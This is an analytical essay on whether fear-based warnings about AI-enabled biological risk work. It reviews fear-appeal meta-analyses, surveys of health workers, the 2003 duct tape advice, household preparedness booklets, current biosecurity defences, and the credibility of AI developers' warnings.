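Four meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, are the main evidence on whether fear appeals work and whether efficacy matters as much as Witte thought. They are Witte and Allen (2000), *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*; Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), *Threatening communication*; Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), *Appealing to Fear*; and Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*.

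Most of their results are values of d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means the average person who received the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

| Review | Evidence | Outcomes | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Experiments on fear appeals up to about 2000 | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most; strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness |
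| Peters and colleagues | Six studies that varied threat and efficacy separately | Behaviour only | More threat helped only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31); more efficacy helped only when threat was high (d = 0.71) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | d = 0.29 on average; 0.43 with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 without one |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | d = 0.31 on average; 0.35 with response efficacy information and 0.18 without it; 0.29 with self-efficacy information and 0.31 without it |

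All four reviews support telling people about a remedy that works. Their findings differ on messages that offer no remedy. Peters and colleagues found that threat alone did not change behaviour, and recommend threatening messages only when pilot tests show that they raise efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without a remedy still worked, though less well, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired.

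The teams disagree partly because they measured success differently. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

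The teams also used different criteria for choosing experiments. Testing whether threat works only in combination with efficacy requires varying both in the same experiment. Peters and colleagues included only studies that did this, and found just six, so a few more could change the answer. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more studies and compared messages that mentioned efficacy with those that did not, but these messages may also have differed in other ways, such as topic or writing quality.

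Many of the 154 samples without an efficacy statement concerned familiar problems, and their participants probably already knew what to do. The figure of 0.21 may therefore not apply to AI-enabled biological risk, where listeners lack that knowledge. A warning without a remedy could have a smaller effect there, or even a negative one.

A better test of hopelessness is to tell people that the recommended action is difficult or doesn't work. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the action, and the fear appeals still had a small positive effect on average (d = 0.23). In the ten that cast doubt on people's ability to carry it out, the average effect was close to zero. Neither set of messages backfired on average, but there are few such comparisons, partly because many researchers think it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves.

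An average can also hide bad reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues report no backfire in the sense that no category of message had a reliably negative effect, but some individual samples did show negative effects. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and +1.40 when it was high. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the pattern matches Witte's prediction.

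### Self-efficacy and the amount of fear

Witte expected a message to work best when it covered both response efficacy and self-efficacy, but Bigsby and Albarracín found that information about self-efficacy added nothing. They also separately analyzed 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within the same experiment. Messages that covered response efficacy alone did about as well (d = 0.73) as those that covered both (d = 0.81).

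Self-efficacy may still matter. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that had varied self-efficacy information by itself, Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise. Its results fit no theory well. According to the figures in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read nothing about efficacy and almost none (−0.11) on those who read only that they were capable of exercising. Each comparison included 40 women, so some of that difference may be chance.

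Telling people that they can do something does not necessarily make them believe it. A 2014 review by Sheeran and colleagues, summarised by Bigsby and Albarracín, examined programmes that had changed people's beliefs. Programmes that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, while those that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy had an effect of 0.98. Both reviews would be right if self-efficacy matters but a reassuring sentence seldom creates it. A nurse who has made a practice call to the health department has better grounds for confidence than one who has only read that reporting is easy.

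More fear did not produce more persuasion once a message was already moderately frightening. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear, and the difference between high and moderate fear was close to zero (d = −0.05), though the plausible range (−0.34 to 0.24) includes both a useful gain and a modest loss. Bigsby and Albarracín report that in studies that follow the same person's fear instead of comparing groups, persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls.

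Vivid detail in warnings about biological weapons may also attract people who want to cause harm. If the detail doesn't persuade anyone, there is little reason to include it.

Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and colleagues revived the debate in 2018 by arguing that such appeals work only in very rare cases, which drew at least seven published replies. Both sides would give similar practical advice about a warning with a good remedy. They disagree about whether a speaker who has no remedy to offer should frighten people anyway.

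### Health workers and an anthrax attack

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have applied the EPPM to bioterrorism by asking health workers whether they would come to work in an emergency. Barnett, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Determinants of emergency response willingness in the local public health workforce*, surveyed 2,993 employees of local health departments in nine US states. After an anthrax attack, 69% said they would respond if their department asked but did not require them to, compared with 83% for severe weather, 80% for pandemic flu and 62% for a radioactive "dirty bomb".

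Barnett and colleagues then sorted the workers by how serious they thought each threat was (threat) and how useful and capable they felt (efficacy). For an anthrax attack, the odds of being willing were 8.24 times as high among workers with low threat and high efficacy as among those who were low on both. Odds ratios are easy to misread, so the last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming that half of the workers who were low on both were willing.

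| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Odds ratio | Share willing if the low-low share were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 50% |
| High | Low | 1.88 | 65% |
| Low | High | 8.24 | 89% |
| High | High | 11.01 | 92% |

Efficacy made far more difference than threat, as the EPPM predicts. But among workers with little confidence, those who took the threat seriously were still somewhat more willing to respond than those who did not, so there is no sign that fear drove people away. In *Characterizing Hospital Workers' Willingness to Respond to a Radiological Event*, the same two groups were about equally willing. A warning that raised alarm without raising confidence might therefore achieve little with health workers, but neither survey suggests it would do much harm.

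Both conclusions call for caution. People may rate themselves capable because they already intend to turn up, and what they say in a survey may not match what they do during an attack. If avoidance is the main symptom of fear control, a voluntary survey is a poor way to detect it, because the workers most inclined to avoid the subject may also have ignored the questionnaire. About a third of those eligible did not answer Barnett and colleagues' survey. For *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic*, researchers invited all 18,612 employees of the Johns Hopkins Hospital, and only 3,426 responded.

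Some of what the researchers measured as efficacy reflected practical conditions. Workers in Barnett and colleagues' survey were much more willing to respond if they expected to be safe at work and on the way there, and less willing if they had dependents. In *Gauging U.S. Emergency Medical Services Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza*, 52% of ambulance workers said they would stay away if they might infect their families. Better wording would not persuade someone who lacks protective equipment and has good reason to worry.

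### Telling fear, denial and fatalism apart

A person who ignores a warning may be frightened, in denial, fatalistic or unconvinced. Fear is an emotion, and a frightened person may still act. Denial is a way to get rid of the fear. Fatalism is the belief that nobody can influence the outcome, so action is pointless. It doesn't require fear, since someone can calmly expect a catastrophe.

In the EPPM, fatalism comes before denial, because frightened people turn to fear control when they doubt every remedy. A warning can create that doubt by accident. Someone who hears that chatbots can evade their safeguards, that screening misses dangerous DNA orders and that vaccines take years may conclude that nothing works, even though the speaker wanted each problem fixed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people about response efficacy before and after the message, and compare their answers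 with those of people who did not receive it.

Researchers often don't even measure fear. Participants were asked about it in only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected. In those 71, the messages raised fear by an average of one standard deviation (d = 1). But they may also have made people angry or disgusted, and few researchers checked which emotion led to the change in attitude or behaviour.

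Denial is harder to measure, because people who are avoiding a subject may not know it. Witte asked readers of her AIDS message whether they wanted to think about the disease and whether they found the message "overblown" or "exaggerated". To support these answers, she also tested readers' memory and had them list their thoughts. Readers who called a warning about AIDS overblown were probably being defensive, since the danger was well established. A reader who says the same about AI and biological weapons may have heard of the 2025 laboratory trial in which chatbots gave novices no clear advantage. Researchers who scored that answer as denial would be mistaking a reasonable objection for a defensive reaction.

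Each reaction needs a different reply:

| Reaction | What the listener might tell a researcher | What the speaker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "This worries me" | Explain what would reduce the danger |
| Denial | "I'd rather not think about it" | Add no more frightening detail, and describe a manageable step |
| Fatalism | "It will happen whatever anyone does" | Give evidence that a particular defence has worked |
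| Reasoned doubt | "The tests don't show that" | Give the evidence and its limits |

Only the first two replies follow directly from Witte's theory. The others are common sense, and researchers would need to test them.

### Evidence from nuclear, climate and AI messages

The health experiments mostly concern dangers that people can avoid by changing their own habits. Nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI are more like AI-enabled biological risk, because most people can do very little about them alone. But there is much less evidence on messages about these dangers.

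Witte grouped nuclear weapons fallout, reactor accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that people dread and feel unable to control. By her theory, frightening messages about them should produce fear control. Her main evidence is an opinion poll taken near the French nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when European governments were assuring people that their own reactors were safe. On average, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted information on preventing accidents and on the effects of radiation. So people living near a reactor still wanted information, but more of them wanted to hear about protection than about the risk of an accident. The poll did not test whether such information would have made them less fearful or less fatalistic.

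A small 1965 experiment by Powell suggests that the target of a threat may matter. According to figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues, a stronger threat to the listener's family improved attitudes to the recommended action (d = 0.84), while a stronger threat to the nation had almost no effect (d = 0.01). Neither group had more than 28 people. If larger studies confirmed the result, it would suggest that warnings about national security are less persuasive, but it would also tempt speakers to exaggerate the danger to each listener's children.

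The two large reviews differ on environmental and social topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24, close to the figure for all topics. Bigsby and Albarracín's more recent review, which left out attitudes, found only 0.06 across 11 comparisons. One possible reason for the weaker result is that people persuaded by a message about a social problem often have no obvious way to act on it.

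Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, they tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting. The gloomy message, designed to provoke negative emotions, raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the others. None of the 11 increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it. That drop is weak evidence of despair, because people who had just finished an exercise may have been less patient with another task, and fatalism was not one of the four outcomes.

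If a gloomy warning about biological weapons worked the same way, people would pass it on without doing anything to reduce the danger, which is close to the worst case in the break-even calculation. Climate communicators can count sharing as a success because their messages don't attract attackers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one of the few studies of a message about AI, is a Harvard survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Their median estimate of that risk rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

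Those answers don't suggest resignation, but they don't rule it out. The estimates concerned AI that developers build "unimpeded", so someone could give a high number and still believe that regulation would work. People can also agree that a problem should be a priority without doing anything about it. The reported changes in perceived risk, confidence and priorities don't show whether people left feeling frightened or powerless. The audience is also unlikely to be typical, since they chose to attend a book talk on AI risk and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more when they arrived.

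The health experiments give little support to Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that talk of extinction fails partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages in 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples used the word "death", and they were not consistently more or less effective than the others. But a smoker warned about dying of lung cancer can quit, whereas people warned about extinction may have nothing they can do. Extinction messages may therefore fail more because they offer no remedy than because they mention death.

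None of these studies tests the EPPM on a warning about AI-enabled biological risk, but such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could write four versions of a warning, all without technical detail, with a stronger or weaker threat and with or without a credible remedy. They could measure fear, avoidance and fatalism separately, then check a few weeks later whether people had acted. To detect an effect of about 0.2, the size Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without a remedy, the researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group they compared. Testing whether threat and efficacy work only in combination would require more people.

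### A danger that one person cannot remove

The EPPM assumes that people who hear a warning can do what it recommends and will benefit from doing so. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. But someone who writes to a legislator in favour of screening DNA orders gets almost no protection from the letter alone. The writer has to believe that screening works, that enough other people will write and that the legislator will listen. Psychologists call the belief that a group can succeed together collective efficacy, and Witte's rule does not score it.

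Without that score, anyone applying the rule can mistake realism for fatalism. Suppose two residents both score low on efficacy. One thinks "my letter won't decide this", which is almost certainly right, but might still join a campaign with a good chance of success. The other thinks screening would make no difference even if every company did it, and so would see no point in joining.

Political action also fits badly into Witte's two kinds of response. She lists "angry protests" by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, in the same sentence as denial and ignoring the reactor. Anger at the health service distracts a smoker from quitting, but a protest by the neighbours might lead the operator to improve safety or close the plant, which would reduce the danger more than anything they could do at home. Some protests are only a way to express fear, and an observer often can't tell which ones.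 But a researcher who counted all anger as failure would misjudge any warning meant to put pressure on AI companies or governments.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they asked for a single action (d = 0.43) as when they asked for a repeated one (d = 0.21). This gives some grounds for optimism about requests for political action, since signing a petition or answering a public consultation is a single action. But the single actions in those experiments were mostly things like vaccinations and medical tests, which protect the person who has them.

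The theory fits much better when the audience's own work can reduce the danger. A nurse can report a strange cluster of illness, and an employee of a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order. Both can understand the purpose of the action and practise it, and neither has to wait for thousands of strangers to do the same. A member of the public who reads the same warning may have no comparable action available, so a low efficacy score may accurately describe their situation.

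## What can a warning ask people to do?

A speaker can ask households to prepare for an outbreak caused by an AI-enabled biological attack, but almost nothing a household does changes whether someone carries out the attack. A family can't test a chatbot, check an order for synthetic DNA or develop a vaccine. A speaker can ask some professionals to make an attack harder or notice one sooner, and can ask citizens to support or oppose rules that affect everyone. If the speaker doesn't distinguish these requests, people may think that storing supplies at home protects the country.

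### Personal, professional and civic actions

| Request | Who can act on it | What it could achieve | How sure is that? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep some food and a reserve of regular medicines | Households | Makes it easier to stay at home in any outbreak | Likely to help a little, but untested in a biological attack |
| Know where official advice will appear | Households | Gets people to reliable instructions sooner | People say they would look for advice, but nobody has measured the benefit |
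| Report unusual illness | Doctors, nurses and laboratories | Starts the response earlier | Good reason to expect a benefit, with few attacks to judge by |
| Check customers and screen orders | DNA suppliers | Makes dangerous material harder to obtain | Screening catches some orders and misses others, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevents |
| Limit access to the riskiest data and tools | Research institutions | Keeps them from people with no legitimate need | Plausible, but it could slow research |
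| Support or oppose a particular rule | Citizens | Could change the defences that everyone relies on | One person's effect is tiny, and the rule itself may not work |

Ordinary outbreak preparation is worthwhile whether or not AI plays a part in the next outbreak, so people lose little if the warning proves wrong. Many have already done some of it. For *Readiness*, Blendon, Benson and colleagues (2003) surveyed 1,007 American adults by telephone that March and found that 84% had enough food and water at home for three days. Medicines were a bigger gap. About half of the adults took prescription drugs regularly, and 43% of those had no extra three-week supply. Only 9% of those without a supply had tried to get one. For most of them, "Ask your doctor about a reserve" would have been a new and specific request, although a doctor or insurer might have refused.

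Some people also choose their own precautions. In the same survey, 10% said they had bought antibiotics, or got a prescription for them, to prepare for a terrorist attack. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, and taking them without medical advice can breed resistant bacteria, so a warning that mentions medicine should tell people what not to buy.

Professionals can do more, often without waiting for anyone else. In 2023 the White House learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a Cambodian man and killed his daughter. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that his team had already agreed to escalate if there was sustained spread between people. Health officials compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise, so he advised against alerting the president. This is one official's account of one natural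 event, but it shows why routine reporting by clinics matters. The records helped prevent a false alarm, and they could also have revealed a real emergency.

The case for asking citizens to act depends on what a rule would do. Panjabi wants wider screening of DNA orders and notes that a bipartisan Senate bill had not advanced since January 2026. Supporters can ask senators to advance it. Other people may have good reasons to oppose a rule such as limits on public biological data, which could also slow the search for medicines.

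### What people wanted to know about an attack

The Pre-Event Message Development Project was the largest effort to test messages about biological attack in advance. According to CDC's *Communicating in the First Hours* (2007), CDC began the project with the Association of Schools of Public Health in November 2002 because of communication problems during the anthrax attacks. Teams led by four universities asked Americans to imagine an attack with plague, botulism, a nerve agent or a radioactive "dirty bomb". *Communicating with the public about emerging health threats* (Wray, Becker and colleagues, 2008) reports 79 focus groups with 884 participants, plus 129 individual interviews. CDC puts the number of focus group participants at 899. Despite the project's name, the researchers mostly tested messages for use once an attack had begun.

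In the first year, the teams held 55 focus groups, 14 of them about plague. Wray, Jupka and colleagues (2004), in *Year 1 Summary Report on Results of Focus Groups Conducted about Plague*, list five things that the public would need to know:

1. What the threat is.
2. What to do if you think you have not been exposed.
3. What to do if you think you may have been exposed, or have met someone who may have been.
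4. What to do if you know you have been exposed.
5. What is known about this particular attack.

Three of the five are instructions. Members of the public also wanted full disclosure, while emergency and health workers hesitated to tell them too much for fear of panic. Many participants believed the government did not have enough drugs. They wanted someone to address that concern, and they wanted a part in local planning.

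The next year, researchers played draft radio and television messages about plague to 94 people in ten groups, showed them a fact sheet, and interviewed another 30 people about its wording. *Year 2 Summary Report on Results of Focus Groups and CRT Interviews* (Wray, Jupka and colleagues, 2004) reports that most groups thought they could follow the advice, but some doubted it would work. People in three groups worried about catching plague at the doctor's office where the fact sheet told them to go. One participant was "about 70 or 80% confident" in the advice and planned to follow it anyway, so some people may follow advice without being sure it will work.

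The television message made most groups more anxious, while the fact sheet left most feeling informed and comforted. A passage about the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency drugs and equipment, reassured some people, but others asked whether the drugs would ever reach them. The fact sheet promised delivery anywhere in the country within 12 hours, and one participant objected that supplying three million people "is not as easy as what is written here". The statement that there was no vaccine for pneumonic plague frightened some readers. The same passage mentioned that a vaccine for another form of plague existed but was unavailable in the United States, which made some of them suspicious.

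The researchers concluded from the first year's results that a message should deal with survival first, then explain the reasons, and then describe what organisations are doing. After the second round, Wray and colleagues again recommended putting the actions first. *Verification analysis of formative research for the development of public communication messages* (Wray, Jupka and colleagues, 2005) compared the plague results with other published research and found broad agreement. People wanted concrete steps and the reasons for them, and they checked sources against each other. Many trusted the federal government least.

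This evidence is better on what people ask for than on what they do. The researchers did not choose participants at random and had no comparison group that received a different message. For ethical reasons, the second-year teams excluded people with a history of trauma or psychiatric illness, so the results may understate how much distress the messages would cause. The same team that produced the plague findings also compared them with other research.

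*Community Reaction to Bioterrorism* (DiGiovanni, Reynolds and colleagues, 2003) was a smaller study with a more realistic simulation. It showed people in a community in the southern United States mock news reports covering nine days of a deliberate outbreak of Rift Valley fever. Emergency workers and their partners differed over how the crisis would affect family harmony and performance at work. A request to professionals may therefore need to cover their families too, which fits the finding that health workers with dependents were less willing to respond.

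A warning about AI would reach people before any attack, so lists of symptoms would be of little use to them. They would probably still want reasons, and want to hear what the authorities are doing. But the recommended order becomes difficult to follow. In an attack, "seek treatment now" can come first because it might save the listener's life. A warning about AI has no such instruction for most people, so it has to rely much more on describing collective defences.

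### Duct tape, February 2003

On 7 February 2003 the US government raised its terrorism alert to orange, meaning a high risk of attack. A few days later it advised households to store water, food and batteries, along with duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical or biological attack. Within days people were joking about the tape. WNYC Studios' *Ready or Not* describes some Americans rushing to the shops and "derision by many others", including the comedian David Letterman. Senator Tom Daschle, whose office had received one of the anthrax letters, said, "We have to do better than duct tape", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

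Very few people followed the advice to buy duct tape. Gallup's *Public Relieved About Terrorism as "Orange" Alert Drags On* (2003) reports a poll of 1,002 adults taken on 17–19 February, in which only 2% had bought duct tape since the alert. That figure slightly understates the advice's success, because 57% already had some. But if the buyers had none before, only about one in 20 of the people who lacked tape bought it. A month later, Blendon and colleagues found that 3% had bought it because of the alerts, while 9% had bought food or water for the same reason, though people can eat spare food whether or not there is an attack.

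The low sales don't prove that people doubted the advice. Blendon and colleagues asked those who had heard the government's recommendations, 55% of the sample, to choose between two statements. Of this group, 56% agreed that following the recommendations would improve their chances of surviving an attack, while 38% agreed that there was nothing they could do and so they were not taking the steps. But only 11% of the same group said they would follow none of the recommendations, so some of the 38% must have planned to do something. Sixty-nine per cent thought the government was asking for about the right amount. The questions covered the recommendations as a whole, so the answers don't show what people thought of tape in particular.

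Confusion explains at least part of the failure better than disbelief does. Only 24% of adults had heard the phrase "shelter in place" and knew what it meant, and only 28% had both tape and sheeting. Sealing a room might help if people knew that a harmful cloud was outside. After a biological attack, though, they might not know until others fell ill hours or days later, so a household with tape had no way to tell when to use it. Robert Blendon urged officials to talk less about tape and batteries and more about how people should respond once an attack happens.

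The alert caused little lasting alarm. Gallup found that the share of people worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism fell from 48% to 36% in ten days. In a separate ABC News/Washington Post poll, summarised by the news site OODA Loop, more than 70% of 1,042 people felt no added stress. People may have been calm partly because no attack came. Their calm also fits Gallup's finding that only 37% thought the alert was a serious matter that applied to them and their families.

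### Booklets for every household

In late 2024, Sweden and Norway mailed households new preparedness booklets that cover war, extreme weather and other emergencies, and ask people to keep enough water, food and other basics to last about a week. Much of the American advice in 2003 was similar, but publicity focused on its oddest item, plastic sheeting, which prepared people for only one rare event. Stored water is also useful in a power cut, so the Nordic request makes sense even to someone who doubts that an attack is likely.

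Delivering a booklet is much easier than getting people to read it. A 2007 study by Hildebrand and Bleetman examined emergency booklets that the British and Israeli governments had sent to citizens. Only 33% of participants in Britain and 22% in Israel remembered reading one, according to *Mass Casualty Decontamination Guidance and Psychosocial Aspects of CBRN Incident Management*, a review of research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Few intended to follow the advice, probably because most did not know what it was. The review adds that taking part in an emergency exercise may teach people more than a leaflet does.

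Those results should not be applied directly to the Nordic booklets, which reached people in different countries after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made war seem closer. They do show that what households have stored is a much better measure of preparedness than how many booklets were read, and that the number posted is not evidence of preparedness. A government could ask a random sample of households what they have stored, both before the booklet arrives and a year later.

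### Defences that a warning can cite

An accurate description of what companies and governments are doing gives listeners a reason to think the problem is manageable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, records broad support for several layers of defence, because any single layer can fail. The table shows where the main layers stood in the United States in late 2026.

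| Defence | What exists | What is voluntary or incomplete | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and safeguards | AI developers test their models and restrict some biological uses | Companies mostly set their own standards | Mandatory outside audits and a government power to stop a release |
| DNA-order screening | Suppliers have screening software, and federal rules promote its use in government-funded research | No rule binds every private supplier | Universal screening, with checks on customers |
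| Outbreak detection | Hospitals, laboratories and wastewater monitoring supply data | Authorities often find an outbreak after it has begun to spread | Nationwide upgrades to wastewater and air monitoring, and an AI system to combine the data |
| Protective equipment, drugs and vaccines | Shops sell masks, and the federal stockpile holds drugs and equipment | No mask suits every attack, and a new germ may have no vaccine | Reserve capacity to make mRNA vaccines quickly |

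Most of the gaps and proposals come from the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, which calls US governance of the field "fragmented and slow". In October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. The accord did not close the gap on AI models. Panjabi points out that it is voluntary and leaves companies largely free to decide which safeguards to use and when a risk is serious enough to act on. A speaker can truthfully say that companies have promised these checks, but not that the law requires them.

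Claims about the danger of current models also need care. Panjabi reports that Bill Gates told Americans AI had crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for the ability to support a biological attack. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report, as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Gates and Guerra may mean different thresholds. Panjabi distinguishes designing a weapon on a computer from producing one in a laboratory, and believes that AI has not removed the physical barriers. A warning should name the ability that a safeguard is supposed to limit, because most listeners won't know what "the model passed its safety threshold" means.

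DNA screening is easier to explain, because the supplier checks each order before filling it. It is also a good example for an audience inclined to fatalism, because researchers proposed a fix for the weakness that AI-designed variants exposed in 2025. It is accurate to tell the public that some suppliers screen orders and that the law does not yet require all of them to. Naming the suppliers that don't screen would help an attacker more than it would help the public.

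BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological agents released in American cities, has often raised alarms over harmless, naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these false positives undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. A warning that mentions detectors should therefore explain what happens after an alarm, including how officials confirm it.

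Protective equipment is the only defence in the table that households can buy for themselves, so it is tempting to oversell it. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security described N95 masks only as an option. One of its officials, Susan Neely, told WNYC Studios that no mask would work in every kind of attack and that the department did not want to present one as "the Holy Grail". This was honest, but it left people to choose among several kinds of mask using "common sense". Reliable equipment matters more for clinicians, because they are more willing to come to work when they expect to be safe there.

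Drugs and vaccines are the hardest defences to promise. The plague groups found the national stockpile comforting until they began to wonder about deliveries. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine for a germ that doesn't exist yet, but a government can build in advance the capacity to make one. Anyone who mentions this capacity in a warning should say how much of it already exists and who would get the first doses.

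Describing real defences might also deter some attackers. According to Owens, the RAND report treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain. Nobody has measured this effect, and news of better defences would not deter someone who expects to succeed anyway.

### Information and advocacy

Most of the missing defences need a new law or more public money, so a warning that never mentions policy leaves out the remedies most likely to matter. A speaker can describe these remedies without campaigning for them. For example, supporters and opponents can both use the information that "a Senate bill would require more suppliers to screen DNA orders, and it has been stalled since January." Adding "Tell your senator to pass it" is legitimate advocacy, but it gives listeners reason to ask whether the speaker chose the facts to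 suit the bill.

A speaker can also end up advocating a policy without asking for anything, by naming only that policy and leaving out its drawbacks and the alternatives. For example, licensing laboratory equipment might hinder an attacker but would also impose paperwork on thousands of legitimate laboratories. A speaker describing the policy fairly would mention both effects and say how uncertain they are.

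Tying the warning to a wider cause is riskier still. The Belfer Center combines its proposals on biological risk with an argument that the United States must keep its lead in AI over China. A reader who rejects that goal may also dismiss DNA screening, which they might have accepted on its own. The same problem arises when an AI company asks for a rule that would mainly burden DNA suppliers, or that the company could meet more easily than a smaller rival could. The rule may still be good, but the company should state its interest before others point it out.

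The duct tape episode shows that even household advice can become political. The government issued the advice a few weeks before invading Iraq, and the opposition leader in the Senate attacked it within days. In the survey by Blendon and colleagues, taken just after the invasion began, 48% of adults thought the military action made an attack on the United States more likely. No poll isolated how much the politics reduced people's willingness to follow the advice, so it is plausible but unproven that the politics damaged trust.

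How much a speaker should risk by taking sides depends on the speaker's job. A campaign group exists to argue for policies, and its audience knows that. A county health officer may need people of every party to accept a vaccine next year, so has more to lose by taking sides on a bill now. The officer can still explain what the bill would change and where to read the arguments against it, then ask for one thing that falls within the job, such as a check that every clinic knows whom to call about an unusual illness.

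## Why would anyone believe the warning?

An AI developer that warns about biological weapons is describing the dangers of its own product. It knows the model better than any outsider, because it trained it and can test it with the safety filters switched off. It also chooses the tests and decides how much of the results to publish. The warning can affect its sales, its value to investors and the laws it has to obey, so listeners have good reason to ask whether a company with nothing to gain would have issued it.

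Some of these interests conflict. An alarming result makes a model sound powerful, but it also means delay, extra safeguards and awkward questions. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique from the research group Epoch AI, raises the worry that companies will test or report too little in order to avoid these consequences. A listener who knows that a speaker has an interest therefore can't tell from that alone whether the warning overstates or understates the danger.

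### The charge of hype

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology was the area of misuse that worried him most. Quartz, a business news site, called the essay a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". On this view, a company that warns the public about what its chatbot can do is also advertising it.

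Other critics see the warnings as a bid for favourable rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by securing safety rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

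A third complaint is about evidence. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, checked every biological citation in a policy paper that argued against releasing the most capable AI models for anyone to download. The best support it found came from Anthropic and rested on "data that no one outside of Anthropic can even see". The policy paper cited both a company blog post and a news report of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, but the testimony repeated the blog post's conclusion, so both citations relied on the same unpublished study.

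The charge about regulation is weaker than it sounds, at least for the laws Anthropic has backed. According to Amodei, the company supported transparency laws in California and New York that exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the laws don't burden start-ups. They do require large rivals to publish the kind of information Anthropic already publishes, which adds little to Anthropic's own work. A ban on downloadable models would more clearly benefit companies that sell access to closed ones.

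Defenders of the developers reply that disclosure is a risky way to advertise. Plaintiffs and investigators could use a written admission that a model might help someone make a weapon, and nervous customers could buy elsewhere. The safeguards also cost money. Amodei puts Anthropic's filters for biological weapons at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and fears that competitors will save money by dropping theirs. Developers also have safer ways to promote their models, such as announcing that one has solved a hard problem in mathematics.

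This reply is convincing only for some warnings. The more a statement could harm the company, the harder it is to dismiss as marketing. "Our technology may one day be dangerous" makes the product sound powerful and exposes the company to very little risk, while "Our filter failed in this test" is an admission a lawyer could use against the company.

### The insiders of September 2026

Employees who publicly criticise their own company are even harder to accuse of marketing. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake.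 He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, each hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion. Telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for its worst risk is unlikely to raise the share price.

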